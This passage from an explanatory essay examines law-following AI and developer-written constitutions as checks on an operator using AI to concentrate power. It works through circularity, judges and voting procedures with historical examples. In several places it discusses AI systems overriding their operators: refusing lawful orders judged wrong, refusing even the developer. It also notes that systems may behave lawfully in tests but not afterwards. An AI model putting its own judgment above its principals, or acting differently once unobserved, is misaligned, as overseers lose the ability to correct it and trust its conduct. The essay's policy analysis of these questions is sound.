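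More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025, according to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain companies that use AI agents, but few disputed that the threat of a lawsuit would deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones. Some worried that treating AI as responsible would draw attention away from its developers. Others pointed out that people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules.

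A law-following system also needs a way to decide what the law is. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it could predict how a court would rule, ignoring any chance that it could bribe the judge or persuade the president to pardon it. But many rules that bind a government never reach a court. A single judge's unusual opinion could also change the behaviour of every such system at once, so they propose that randomly chosen panels of judges settle disputes over what the law requires. They leave open whether an American president could order government AI to follow the president's own reading of the law. If so, a president might be able to make the AI break the law just by supplying a legal opinion that supports the order.

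Developers also can't yet guarantee that an AI will follow the law in every situation, and a system might behave lawfully in tests but not afterwards. Existing laws may not cover what AI can do, either. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, there may be no law against an official reading a public petition and remembering a neighbour's name. A system that reads every petition and remembers every name could do much more harm without breaking any rule.

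The operator could remove this safeguard by changing the law that requires it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest backing it up with computer chips that run only approved AI agents. This could make a quiet change harder, but somebody would still control the list of approved agents.

### Rules written by the developers

Some developers have published rules about power. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic's rules for its Claude models are much more detailed. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values the company wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage telling Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if the request comes from Anthropic itself.

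This could stop more than a law-following system would. Under Claude's constitution, whether power is legitimate depends partly on how someone gained it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether its holder acts openly. An operator might gain power fairly by winning a vote but still escape those checks. But most requests wouldn't look like an attempt to seize power. For ordinary decisions, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh many values, including privacy, political freedom and the rule of law, in no fixed order. A request to match two lists of names could seem harmless to a model that didn't know one of them came from a petition.

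The operator couldn't rewrite Anthropic's document, but it could buy a different model or retrain one that anybody can download. Anthropic can also delete the rule against helping Anthropic itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make the text hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft and people will find mistakes in it. That is sensible for a new document, but it means the text doesn't yet bind Anthropic as a national constitution binds a government. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, warn that calling it a constitution may obscure who has power over the AI's behaviour and who is accountable for it.

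### What if the operator writes the law?

A system that refused every unlawful order would still dismiss the packer if the operator first changed the law to make her petition a ground for dismissal. The circularity argument is therefore a serious objection to relying on law-following AI. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to developers' values because, in a republic, several elected bodies make the law and independent judges review it. That reason disappears if one operator both makes the law and reviews it. They don't claim that following the law would always be enough.

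The system could put a constitution or treaty above the operator's new rules. It would then not apply the dismissal rule, because the constitution protected petitions. But if it settled doubtful cases by predicting what the courts would say, and the operator commanded the courts, it would predict whatever the operator wanted. Applying the law as it stood on a fixed date would avoid this, but would also stop an honest parliament from correcting a bad law.

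The system could instead check how a rule was made. It might accept a change only after parliament had approved it in a public vote and an independent court had confirmed the procedure, with each signing digitally. This would stop the operator from adding a ground for dismissal overnight. This safeguard would fail if the operator could replace the people who sign, or the system itself.

A third reply is that some orders are wrong even when they are lawful. After German reunification, courts convicted East German border guards who had shot people trying to escape, although the guards said East German law had allowed it. The European Court of Human Rights upheld convictions of former East German leaders and a guard in 2001. An AI could follow the same principle and refuse to punish the packer under any statute. But someone, probably the developer, would have to decide which laws were bad enough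 to disobey. A model that could reject an operator's law could also reject an unpopular reform that voters had chosen.

Law-following AI would therefore help most before the operator controlled the law, when taking that control might still require an illegal act. Even then, the system would need to check how a vote was conducted as well as its formal result. The Reichstag passed Hitler's Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94 after police had arrested the Communist members or driven them into hiding. A system that only counted votes would have accepted the act.
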